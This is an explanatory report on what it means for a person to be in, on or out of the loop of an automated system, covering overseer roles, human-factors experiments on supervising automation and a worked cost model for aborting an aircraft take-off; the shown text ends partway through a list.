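# Human in, on or out of the loop: how role and operating context decide

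## What "in", "on" and "out of" the loop mean

In control engineering, a loop is a repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, decides what to do, acts, and takes in information about the result. A thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off. When a machine can complete this cycle without help, people's role is usually described as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A person is in the loop if the process produces no result until that person acts or approves. A person is on the loop if the process runs by default but the person watches it and can stop or change a decision before it takes effect. People are out of the loop if nobody can affect the individual decision in time, so they can act only beforehand or afterwards.

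Writers on weapons, aircraft, medicine and law use these phrases differently. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how regulators place people in automated decisions, counts anyone who takes part in a particular decision made with an algorithm as "in the loop". That includes people whom others would call "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that computer scientists use "in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples that a learning program requests and needs, and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation but may never do so.

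### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux sort the positions by the person's causal role, asking what the process would do without her. She is in the loop if the process can never produce an output without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but she could step in to prevent, modify or override one. They call a person in the loop a gate and a person on the loop a switch.

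Whether someone is a gate or a switch does not depend on their attention or skill. A clerk who must click "approve" is a gate, even if they click within two seconds without reading. An engineer who watches every decision closely for a year but never touches the controls is a switch. Baum and Laux add that her watching still matters, since she would have stopped a faulty output had one appeared. If she does step in, she becomes a necessary cause of that one outcome, as the clerk is, but she still differs from the clerk because all the other outcomes went ahead without her.

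A quick test is what happens when the person does nothing, perhaps because she has fallen ill or the connection has dropped. A process with a gate waits, while one with a switch carries on. Which is safer depends on the task. A bank transfer that waits until Monday rarely hurts anyone, but a missile defence that waits for an absent officer may respond too late.

The same break appears in the best-known scale of automation, which descends from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978). Its ten levels range from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) took up the scale again in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".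 On the scale, this increase in machine authority is the same size as the others. Baum and Laux hold that the person's causal role changes in kind between the two levels, from a gate that must open before the computer acts to a switch that can stop it.

The "restricted time" at level 6 could be ten minutes or half a second, and half a second is too short for anyone to read a message and judge it. Whether a person can use a veto depends on the decision window, the time between the first moment they could notice a problem and the last moment at which acting still helps. When the window is shorter than a person needs, someone with a veto button is effectively out of the loop, even if they are nominally on it.

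### Acting beforehand or afterwards

Baum and Laux define "on the loop" more broadly than many writers do. Besides the person who watches in real time, they include the reviewer who reads the logs each week and adjusts the system, and the person who sets constraints before the system runs and revises them based on what it does. They include all three because each corrects a live process that would otherwise continue unchanged. They count setting constraints only if the choices are aimed at a particular deployment and stay open to revision, and otherwise consider it ordinary design.

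They also point out that neither the weekly reviewer nor the constraint-setter can become a cause of an individual decision, because the reviewer arrives after it has taken effect and the constraint-setter finishes before it comes up. This report is about individual decisions, so from here on it uses the narrower definition, under which people who can act only before a decision comes up or after it takes effect are out of the loop for that decision. If an office holds a day's decisions and releases them only after someone has had the chance to strike any out, that person is on the loop, however many hours pass. Baum and Laux classify this case the same way.

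A person who is out of the loop can therefore still have a good deal of control over a machine. She can restrict it in advance to an area, a length of time or a list of permitted actions, and these limits hold while nobody is watching. But she gives up the chance to examine each case as it arises.

### Which loop?

These labels mean little unless we specify which loop they refer to. Crootof and colleagues use a lift as an example. If the loop consists only of moving the cabin up and down on request, no human has been in it since lifts stopped having operators. If it also includes choosing the floor and deciding when to call the lift, the passenger is in it and makes most of the decisions.

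A higher-stakes example comes from *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl. It concerns the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds a target on the aircraft's radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates an intercept. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the guidance that follows. Both descriptions are accurate, so people can choose whichever one reassures or alarms their audience.

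Loops can also be nested and run at different speeds. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a writing assistant that drafts a sentence for a scientific article. The assistant may search online for material, and a smaller loop determines when to stop searching. Another loop checks the spelling of a word when the assistant's confidence in it is low. An author who must accept the sentence before it goes into the article is a gate on the outer loop, but she is out of the inner loops, which may have run many times before she sees anything.

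Before asking where the person fits in a system, Parasuraman and colleagues divide the system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different extent, so any measure of automation has to include both how many functions the machine performs and how much authority it has in each.

Each function can have its own position too. Crootof and colleagues mention companies that screen job applicants by software. In a variation on their case, the software collects CVs and video interviews and scores them with nobody involved. It then proposes a shortlist, which a recruiter must approve. The rejections go out the next morning unless someone in the office stops them. People are out of the loop for gathering and analysing, in it for choosing and on it for acting, so "a human in the loop" describes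 only one of the four functions. The recruiter may also be approving a list of ten without seeing the three hundred people whom the software scored lower, so her approval is only as reliable as the software's gathering and analysis.

Baum and Laux give the example of an autonomous car whose driver holds several positions at once. The car changes lane only if the driver confirms, so for lane changes the driver is a gate. It picks its own route around traffic and follows it unless the driver objects, so for routing the driver is a switch. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver can only adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law. Baum and Laux call this "anticipatory" control and classify it as on the loop. In the narrower usage, the driver has set limits in advance but is out of the loop for the braking decision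 itself. Whether this car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which function is meant.

Holding two positions can cause problems. Baum and Laux doubt that someone who must act for a process to work can easily keep the distance a good overseer needs, because she is part of that process. Where no second person is available at the front line, they suggest that an independent reviewer examine the overall pattern of decisions, and that the interface show the operator where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They expect these measures to reduce the problem but not remove it.

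### What the person is there to do

We can know whether a person is in, on or out of the loop without knowing why she was put there. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who insist on a human seldom say what the human is for, and without that nobody can tell whether having one works. They list nine roles, which they describe as examples rather than a complete list.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
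|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Put right errors, fit a general answer to the particular case, or counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes transfusions, for a patient who refuses them |
| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the aircraft into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | An official explains a refusal of parole |
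| Dignitary | Ensure that people are not treated as mere objects | A judge passes sentence even if software could predict reoffending better |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | A physician keeps the final say over software advice |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something | A reviewer's presence ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A trader has to approve each high-frequency trade |
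| Warm body | Keep a job | A driver stays in an automated truck |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software |

The powers a person needs depend on their role. To correct errors, they must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, they need insight into how the machine reached it but, as Crootof and colleagues observe, no power to change it. Someone who is to be held fairly accountable needs the most, namely authority, information, judgement and time. Someone whose real function is to absorb the blame only has to be present.

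The human's role also affects the choice between a gate and a switch. Friction requires a gate, because a process with a switch runs at full speed until somebody intervenes. A switch is often enough for a resilience role, since the point is to let the machine work until it fails. Correction can use either, and how well it works has to be judged from evidence. Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which accused people and began to garnish their wages with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. Even if they do, human review was a poor safeguard, because nearly half of the reviewed findings were still wrong.

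When a person's role is to correct the machine, the source of her judgement also matters. Sometimes she knows something the machine doesn't, as when Schrills and Franke imagine emergency staff who know that a patient does not speak the local language and will need more help than the software predicts. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care and has used it for so long that her idea of a dangerous case has come to match that of the system's models. She can still override the system, but she may miss what it misses. Baum and Laux therefore ask whether she could have reached the same judgement independently, a test she can fail whether she is in the loop or on it.

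A person can have several roles at once, and the stated role sometimes hides the real one. Professionals who want to protect their jobs, for example, have good reason to say that they are there to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues ask whether the person at the wheel of an automated truck is there to correct the software, to preserve a driver's job or to take on liability after a crash. If the software became good enough, the first purpose would justify replacing the driver, but the second would not. They suspect that designers would be reluctant to admit to the third.

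### The conditions of use

Crootof and colleagues insist that context also matters. They use "context" to cover existing law, the kind of harm at issue, urgency, the distribution of power, and what the particular person can bring to the task. A shorter list is enough to compare cases as different as a cockpit and a credit office.

- Time available, measured by the decision window.
- Number of decisions. A person who can examine one case an hour with care cannot examine a thousand.
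- Stakes: what a wrong decision costs, and who pays.
- Reversibility. Later review can repair a wrongly refused benefit, though perhaps not the months without it. It cannot bring back a passenger.
- Quality of information, meaning whether the person sees enough, and sees it independently enough, to judge the machine's output.
- Communication links, which have to carry the facts to the person and her command to the machine before the window closes.

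Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, match the three positions to two of these conditions, the pace of decisions and the availability of communication. They put the human in the loop when actions are discrete and far enough apart to leave time to evaluate each recommendation, as in trajectory planning. They put the human on the loop when human decisions may be too slow and nobody needs to approve each one. When regular communication is impossible, they put the human out of the loop and the machine works alone, perhaps after some initial guidance.

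This is a sensible first answer, and some well-known designs follow it. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes NASA's Remote Agent, software for directing uncrewed spacecraft on distant missions. NASA designed it to run with people out of the loop because signals would have taken too long to travel to Earth and back when a problem was urgent.

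NASA's early Mars rovers, an example from the same source, are an exception to the rule. They could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them from Earth. The stakes outweighed the difficulty of communicating with Mars. It probably helped that a rover can usually sit still while people confer, whereas a spacecraft with an urgent fault cannot wait.

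The middle of the rule has a further difficulty, because a person who is too slow to approve an action may well be too slow to veto it. Putting her on the loop helps only if problems develop more slowly than individual actions, or if most actions need no attention and she can focus on the few that do. Pace alone does not determine which of these conditions holds.

The rule also leaves out the role the person plays. Predicting which sewers need maintenance and sentencing an offender are both slow enough for a person to approve every decision. But Crootof and colleagues see a great deal at stake for human dignity in sentencing, and little in sewer maintenance. A city might reasonably let software schedule sewer repairs while its courts keep a judge, even when accuracy doesn't require one.

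### Is the vocabulary worth keeping?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor altogether. In *Humanwashing*, they argue that the phrase "human in the loop" does for AI products what greenwashing does for polluting ones. The metaphor, they say, comes from robotics, where a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a motor, and the effect returns to the sensor. A system that scores loan applications lacks this loop because its scores do not routinely flow back to the many sources of its data. They also say the phrase conflates two meanings: keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing her without expecting her to act, whereas a person in a control loop changes what happens. A vendor can therefore use the phrase to imply that a person has control when the product only keeps that person informed, and has a motive to do so wherever the law restricts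 only decisions that software makes alone.

The missing return path is a problem for the loop metaphor but not for the distinction. Whether a loan decision can go out without a person's approval doesn't depend on whether we call the process a loop, a chain or a pipeline. The point about information and control is a more serious objection. Someone who receives every alert but cannot stop anything is out of the loop, though in ordinary English we would tend to say she is in it.

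Bradshaw and colleagues criticise the scales. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended that the department abandon its debate over levels of autonomy because a mission consists of many changing functions, some simultaneous, each with its own division of labour. Bradshaw and colleagues agree and add that the levels do not form a consistent order, because a single number cannot express both a machine's freedom from outside control and its ability to look after itself. A machine with great freedom but little of this ability invites over-trust. The rovers could look after themselves but had little freedom.

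This criticism applies strongly to any statement of the form "the system operates at level 6", but much less to a statement that the driver must approve lane changes. Naming the loop, the function and the role removes most of the ambiguity that the critics object to. It also answers several of the questions that Wilson and colleagues would ask instead of using the slogan: who takes part, at what point, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether it makes any difference. Crootof and colleagues mention the clerk at a motor vehicle office who answers every complaint with "that's all the computer will let me do". Calling her a human in the loop makes her sound like a safeguard, so it is clearer to describe her role as an interface to a decision that she cannot change.

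These descriptions still have two weaknesses. A description fixed at the design stage goes out of date when the division of work shifts during an operation, which is why Schrills and Franke warn against reducing the human in the loop to a static checkpoint. A person can also have real power to approve or stop the machine's actions and still fail to use it well. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) traces many such failures to technical design choices outside the person's control. Others arise in the person, who may have lost track of what the machine is doing by the time she has to act.

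## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Psychologists explained why people lose track of a machine well before they ran many experiments on the problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. She wrote that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining work is usually watching the machine and occasionally taking over from it, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

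### How watching weakens performance

Someone who runs a process by hand notices odd readings because she is already looking at them to decide what to do next. A person who only watches lacks that reason to look, and so gets fewer cues. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated while an engine gradually failed. The pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot itself failed, and the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before recovering.

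People who supervise automation also get less practice at manual control. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may overshoot like a beginner, and then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy corrections. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

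People come to trust a machine that keeps working. Complacency is the habit of checking reliable automation too little because one expects it to be right, and it shows in where a person looks. Automation bias, which overlaps with complacency, is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking. It shows in a person's decisions, since she may follow wrong advice or do nothing because no alarm has sounded. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit in 1987, who tried to take off with the flaps and slats wrongly set. The warning system they relied on had failed, and only one person on board survived the crash.

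People can become complacent without being lazy. An annotated reading list in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) treats complacency as a matter of attention, with people giving less of it to whatever a machine is handling. This is a sensible use of limited attention if the machine is nearly always right. Employers also often buy the machine to free people for other tasks.

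When the automation fails, the person supervising it has to take over at once. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this. The process is also behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual but probably has less.

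Bainbridge saw a further problem that neither practice nor attention would solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging those decisions and can at best ask whether they look acceptable.

The obvious ways to keep operators attentive work badly. Operators who must log readings can copy down numbers without noticing what they are, and those who face artificially frequent computer failures will stop trusting the computer. Bainbridge preferred a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that was not possible, practice on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

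### Out of the loop in mind or in position

This loss of awareness and skill, which makes a person slow or wrong when she has to take back control, is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Here "out of the loop" describes a state of mind, whereas the positions in, on and out of the loop describe what a person can do. Kaber and Endsley count anyone removed from direct, real-time control as out of the loop, including an operator who accepts or rejects a computer's actions. That operator is in the loop by position if the computer has to wait for her answer. Wilson and colleagues read the early research as mainly about information rather than control.

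Someone can therefore have a position in the loop without following what the system is doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites developers who review programs written by software agents and become "cognitively distant from the code", which makes even simple faults hard to find and fix. Conversely, engineers on the ground may understand a distant spacecraft's fault but be unable to act in time. Neither state is dangerous in itself. A lift passenger, for example, can safely know nothing about the brakes because nobody expects her to operate them. The performance problem arises when a design relies on a person to take over but also prevents that person from staying ready to do so.

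Researchers measure readiness partly through situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. To measure this awareness, they often freeze a simulation at random moments and ask the participant about its current state.

### Experiments with different divisions of work

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had students do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored specialist knowledge to recommend a choice. They varied how much control the students kept, and then the expert system failed. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the students' level of control strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from actively working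 out information to passively receiving it. If they were right, giving a passive operator more information would not be enough to prevent the loss.

These results encouraged the view that a middle level of automation is best. Endsley and Kaber tested this view at ten levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), using an experiment outlined in Kaber and Endsley (1997). Thirty university students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

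Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and the student had to work by hand for one minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times to ask questions. The levels of automation differed in who monitored the screen, thought up options, chose one and carried it out.

| Level | Who thinks up options | Who chooses | Who carries out | Main results |
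|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both | Many boxes handled |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many boxes handled, but slow recovery after a failure |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Few boxes missed, but poorer understanding |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few boxes missed and better understanding, but slow recovery |
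| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |

No level of automation was best at everything. In batch processing, students lined up boxes in advance for the computer to handle. This was among the most productive levels in normal running but among the worst after a failure, apparently because the students were thinking about future boxes and ignoring what was happening at the time.

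Contrary to what the 1995 experiment would suggest, students understood priorities and progress better when they did not have to choose the strategy alone, including under full automation. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to a lighter load, which left more time to look at the screen. But under automated decision making, students recovered slowly when they had to take over, even though they understood the task relatively well.

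The experiment was a weak test of surprise, because someone who has just had two failures in ten minutes probably expects a third. It was also small. If the students' 120 trials were spread evenly, each level had twelve, half of them with failures.

### Pooling the experiments

In 2014, researchers combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which covers both the machine's functions and its authority. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and compared that order with the order of the results. A correlation of +1 means the two orders match, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

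| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to go with better performance in normal running and worse performance after a failure. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The method kept the order of the results but discarded the size of the differences, so the correlations show how consistently the results went in one direction, not how many seconds or errors an extra step of automation adds. Endsley and Kaber's experiment doesn't fit the overall pattern, because it showed almost no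 relation between degree of automation and recovery, and awareness rose with automation.

The best-known claim from the meta-analysis is that the harm grows sharply once the machine chooses actions as well as analysing information. The proposed explanation, that people no longer have to keep track of the situation when the machine chooses for them, is plausible. In six experiments that covered this shift, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them measured that performance, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks.

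A separate experiment, reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), gives the idea some support. It compared manual control, partial automation and full automation in a weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and they tracked better than under manual control. Leaving them the final decision seems to have kept them more alert while preserving some of the benefits of automation.

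Advice to choose a middle level of automation looks weaker after the meta-analysis, which found no degree of automation below which the benefits come without drawbacks. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report that surveys the same line of research, concludes that systems which help people understand events, especially by combining large and varied sets of data, are the most useful and the least likely to leave them out of the loop. Systems that handle a whole function, from gathering data to acting, leave people furthest out of the loop. Intermediate levels improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to solve the out-of-the-loop problem.

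The committee also describes an "automation conundrum," in which the more reliable and extensive the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they must take over. Greater reliability may still make the whole arrangement safer, if the reduction in failures outweighs people's poorer recovery from those that remain.

### Do the results hold for professionals?

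Most participants in these experiments were students who had recently learned the task, whereas a nuclear operator has years of training, works in a crew and knows the plant well. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that the military participants in one of those four were not experts in the work they were given. The four experiments do not show the expected pattern. For example, air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, while airline pilots did better with more automation in normal operation.

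These four experiments don't refute the pattern either, because half of it concerns performance after a failure, and only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured that.

Jamieson and Skraaning had their own reasons for doubt. Their slides for *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) list realistic studies of control-room automation going back to 1997. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports their direct test of the lumberjack effect, in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked by hand or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, but the expected drop in workload and harm to performance after a failure did not appear.

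Wickens and colleagues raise five objections. The most serious is that the procedure software kept working in the simulator when a plant valve failed to close, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself breaks down or gives bad advice. Software that helps a crew manage faults might well improve their response to a faulty valve, but that would be little evidence of how they would cope if the software told them to take the wrong step.

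Wickens and colleagues also object to how Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness. The operators had to judge how important various plant readings were, which an expert may know from training. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment had no measure of performance in normal running, so it could not show a trade-off between normal running and failure. With eight crews, it may also have been too small to detect a real difference. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did get worse as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight, though they accept that self-ratings are open to challenge.

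On this evidence, neither side knows how professional crews perform when highly automated support fails. The simulator experiment gives some reason to think that working support can help a trained crew handle a fault in the plant, but it doesn't show what the same crew would do if the support misled them. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question remains open and call for more experiments of this kind.

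The dispute suggests that "failure" is too broad a word for designers. They need to know whether they are preparing for a broken plant with working software or for broken software, because the same automation could help with one and hurt with the other. The operator's experience may matter too. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the laboratory results could guide design for simple work, so those results may apply better to a new hire watching one screen than to a nuclear crew.

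A single scale is also hard to apply to complex equipment. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that had written policies around fixed levels of automation. Pilots can use an autopilot, an automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which cannot be ranked from less to more automated. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

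### Moving work between person and machine

If watching for hours is the problem, a system could give the person some of the work back from time to time. In *What to Automate*, Taylor and colleagues (2013) blame many of automation's bad effects on designers who fix its type and level in advance. Adaptive automation instead moves work between the system and the person as conditions change. The trigger may be a set time, a critical event, a drop in the person's performance, or bodily signals. Bainbridge's spell of manual control in each shift was a simple version of this.

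The experiments are mostly encouraging. According to the National Academies, studies have found lower workload, more engagement during manual periods, better joint performance and better retention of skills. These benefits come from different experiments, so a single design may not provide all of them. In a 2004 experiment that the committee cites, Kaber and Endsley varied both the level of automation and the time spent under it. The level mainly affected awareness, while the time mainly affected workload. Regular manual periods may therefore raise or lower an operator's workload without doing much for her understanding during automated control.

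Adaptive automation also creates more handovers, which is when problems start. When the system decides on a change, the person may not expect it. Adaptable automation leaves that decision to her, so she can prepare. In a 2021 review comparing the two approaches, Gloria Calhoun found that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, performance and people's preferences, although she had few studies to draw on. With adaptable automation, however, a person may be too busy to change the settings when she most needs help. The National Academies therefore mention a mixed approach, in which the person makes some changes and the system makes others.

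A system that makes changes itself has to detect when the person is losing track of the situation. Pausing the task to ask the person questions works in a laboratory but not in a moving aircraft, so researchers have looked for measures that do not interrupt the work, as in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025). Even with a good measure, the system would still have to decide whether handing back control would help someone who had already lost track or make things worse.

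Another approach, from newer work on human-autonomy teaming, in which people share tasks with fairly independent machines, lets the operator pick from a "playbook" of prepared behaviours and either add details or leave them to the machine. According to the National Academies, this reduces workload even when conditions are unpredictable or the prepared behaviours don't quite fit, and it has worked in studies where several people controlled several uncrewed aircraft.

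However, the committee warns that operators who queue tasks may lose awareness and miss the need to step in. Endsley and Kaber's students had the same difficulty when they queued boxes for the computer. When the committee reported in 2022, no one had combined playbooks with more advanced AI based on deep learning. The good results come from machines with a limited set of behaviours, which users found easy to understand, and machines that can produce new behaviours may be harder to follow.

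## Two cockpit decisions made in seconds: aborting a take-off and avoiding the ground

An operator who has lost track of a machine may recover if she has time to look around. Some cockpit decisions leave only a second or two, which can be too short even for a pilot who has followed everything. Two examples are whether to abort a take-off when an engine alarm sounds and whether to pull up before the aircraft hits the ground. Airlines usually let the pilot decide whether to abort. The US Air Force lets a computer pull the aircraft up if the pilot does not.

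### The rule for aborting a take-off

An aircraft speeding up along a runway eventually goes too fast to stop before the end. To abort a take-off, the pilot must start slowing down by the time the aircraft reaches V1, the take-off decision speed. V1 depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight, how much runway it has used and whether it could lift off safely with one engine failed. Under the standard rule described in *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), the pilot aborts if an engine fails below V1. If it fails at V1 or above, she takes off and makes an emergency landing.

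The rule is hard to apply because the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alarm, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies an abort and pull back the throttles of all the engines. The alarm may be false, and other events, such as a blown tyre or a bird strike, can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure. The pilot also has to translate the message "Engine failure" into an action, which takes time because it means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki notes that pilots sometimes get this wrong.

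Designers already take some decisions away from the crew at this stage. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1. Software holds back a true alarm with the crew out of the loop, presumably because they must continue the take-off after V1 anyway and the bell would only distract them.

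### Comparing the pilot with a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to decide whether a person or a machine should handle a task like this. For each of them, one needs to know how often they miss a real failure and how often they react to a failure that isn't there. One also needs to know how likely a failure is and what right and wrong decisions cost or gain. If right decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of either decision-maker is:

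(chance of a failure × chance of missing it × cost of a miss) + (chance of no failure × chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm)

Whoever has the lower expected cost should decide.

A simplified take-off example, with invented numbers, shows how this works. An engine alarm has sounded below V1, and the choice is between a machine that aborts at once whenever the alarm sounds and a pilot who decides for herself whether to abort.

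- p is the chance that the alarm is true.
- F is the cost of a needless abort.
- D is the cost of a late or missed abort.
- m is the chance that the pilot wrongly continues after a true alarm.
- f is the chance that the pilot aborts after a false alarm.
- L is the chance that the pilot decides to abort after a true alarm but responds too late.

The machine never misses a true alarm, so its only cost comes from needless aborts:

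Machine: (1 − p)F

The pilot can fail on a true alarm in two ways, by continuing when she should stop or by stopping too late. She can also abort needlessly, though less often than the machine:

Pilot: p[m + (1 − m)L]D + (1 − p)fF

Suppose that p = 0.8, F = 1, D = 20, m = 0.002 and f = 0.3. If the machine decides, the expected loss is 0.2. If the pilot decides and always responds in time (L = 0), the expected loss is 0.092, less than half as much. If she responds too late half the time (L = 0.5), it is about 8.1, roughly forty times the machine's. The pilot's and the machine's expected losses are equal when L is about 0.007, so on these numbers the pilot should decide only if she is late for fewer than about one in 150 true alarms.

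The crossover is so low because one late response in 100 alarms does more harm than the pilot's judgement prevents. Of those 100 alarms, 20 are false. The machine aborts on all 20 and the pilot on six, so her judgement avoids 14 needless aborts and prevents 14 units of harm. A single late response adds 20.

Other assumptions give different crossovers.

| Change to the example | The pilot is the better choice if L is below |
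|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Half of all alarms are true (p = 0.5) | 3.3% |
| One alarm in ten is true (p = 0.1) | 31% |
| A late or missed abort costs less (D = 5) | 3.3% |
| A needless abort costs more (F = 5) | 4.2% |
| The pilot never aborts on a false alarm (f = 0) | 1.1% |
| The pilot aborts on nine false alarms in ten (f = 0.9) | The machine is always better |

The reliability of the alarm matters most here. When nine alarms in ten are false, the pilot can be late nearly a third of the time and still do better than a machine that acts on every alarm. Most alarms can be false even with a good sensor, because engines rarely fail. If engines failed in four take-offs in a million and the sensor caught every failure but gave one false alarm per million take-offs, p would be 0.8. With 36 false alarms per million take-offs, p would fall to 0.1, even though more than 99.99 per cent of take-offs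 would still have no false alarm.

The last row of the table shows the problem with pilots deferring to the alarm. A pilot who almost always obeys it makes nearly the same needless aborts as the machine, but more slowly. Putting a pilot in this loop helps only if she can tell false alarms from true ones.

### How the better choice changes with speed

L varies during the take-off roll. Far below V1 the pilot has time to think, so L is close to zero, but just below V1 she has almost no time. The better decision-maker can therefore change within a few seconds, even if the pilot's skill and the machine's stay the same.

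Inagaki reached this conclusion with a fuller model, in analyses published between 1997 and 2000. His model allows for false alarms, for pilots who misread the situation, and for pilots who hesitate because they cannot tell whether an alarm is true. The harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation. He calculated the expected loss once an alarm has sounded and showed that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances. This arrangement is known as situation-adaptive autonomy.

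These results are mathematical, so they are only as reliable as their assumptions. They show that always leaving the decision to the pilot, or always to the machine, can be worse than switching between the two. An airline would still need real figures for false alarms, delays and costs to decide at what speed to switch.

Inagaki also asked what it would take to leave the pilot in charge at all speeds. He proposed a display that reads "Go" or "Abort", so that the pilot no longer has to interpret "Engine failure". The crew would keep their authority while the computer did more of the analysis. Clearer advice would save time, but the pilot would still have to read it and act. In experiments published in 1999, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority passed between person and computer.

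The illustrative example is cruder than Inagaki's model and leaves out several things that could change the result:

- It treats the machine as if it never broke down. Inagaki points out that people may have to watch an unreliable computer closely, which adds to their work when they are busiest.
- It holds F constant, although a needless abort is more dangerous at high speed, when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. This favours the pilot near V1, but in the table even a fivefold rise in F moves the crossover only to 4.2 per cent.
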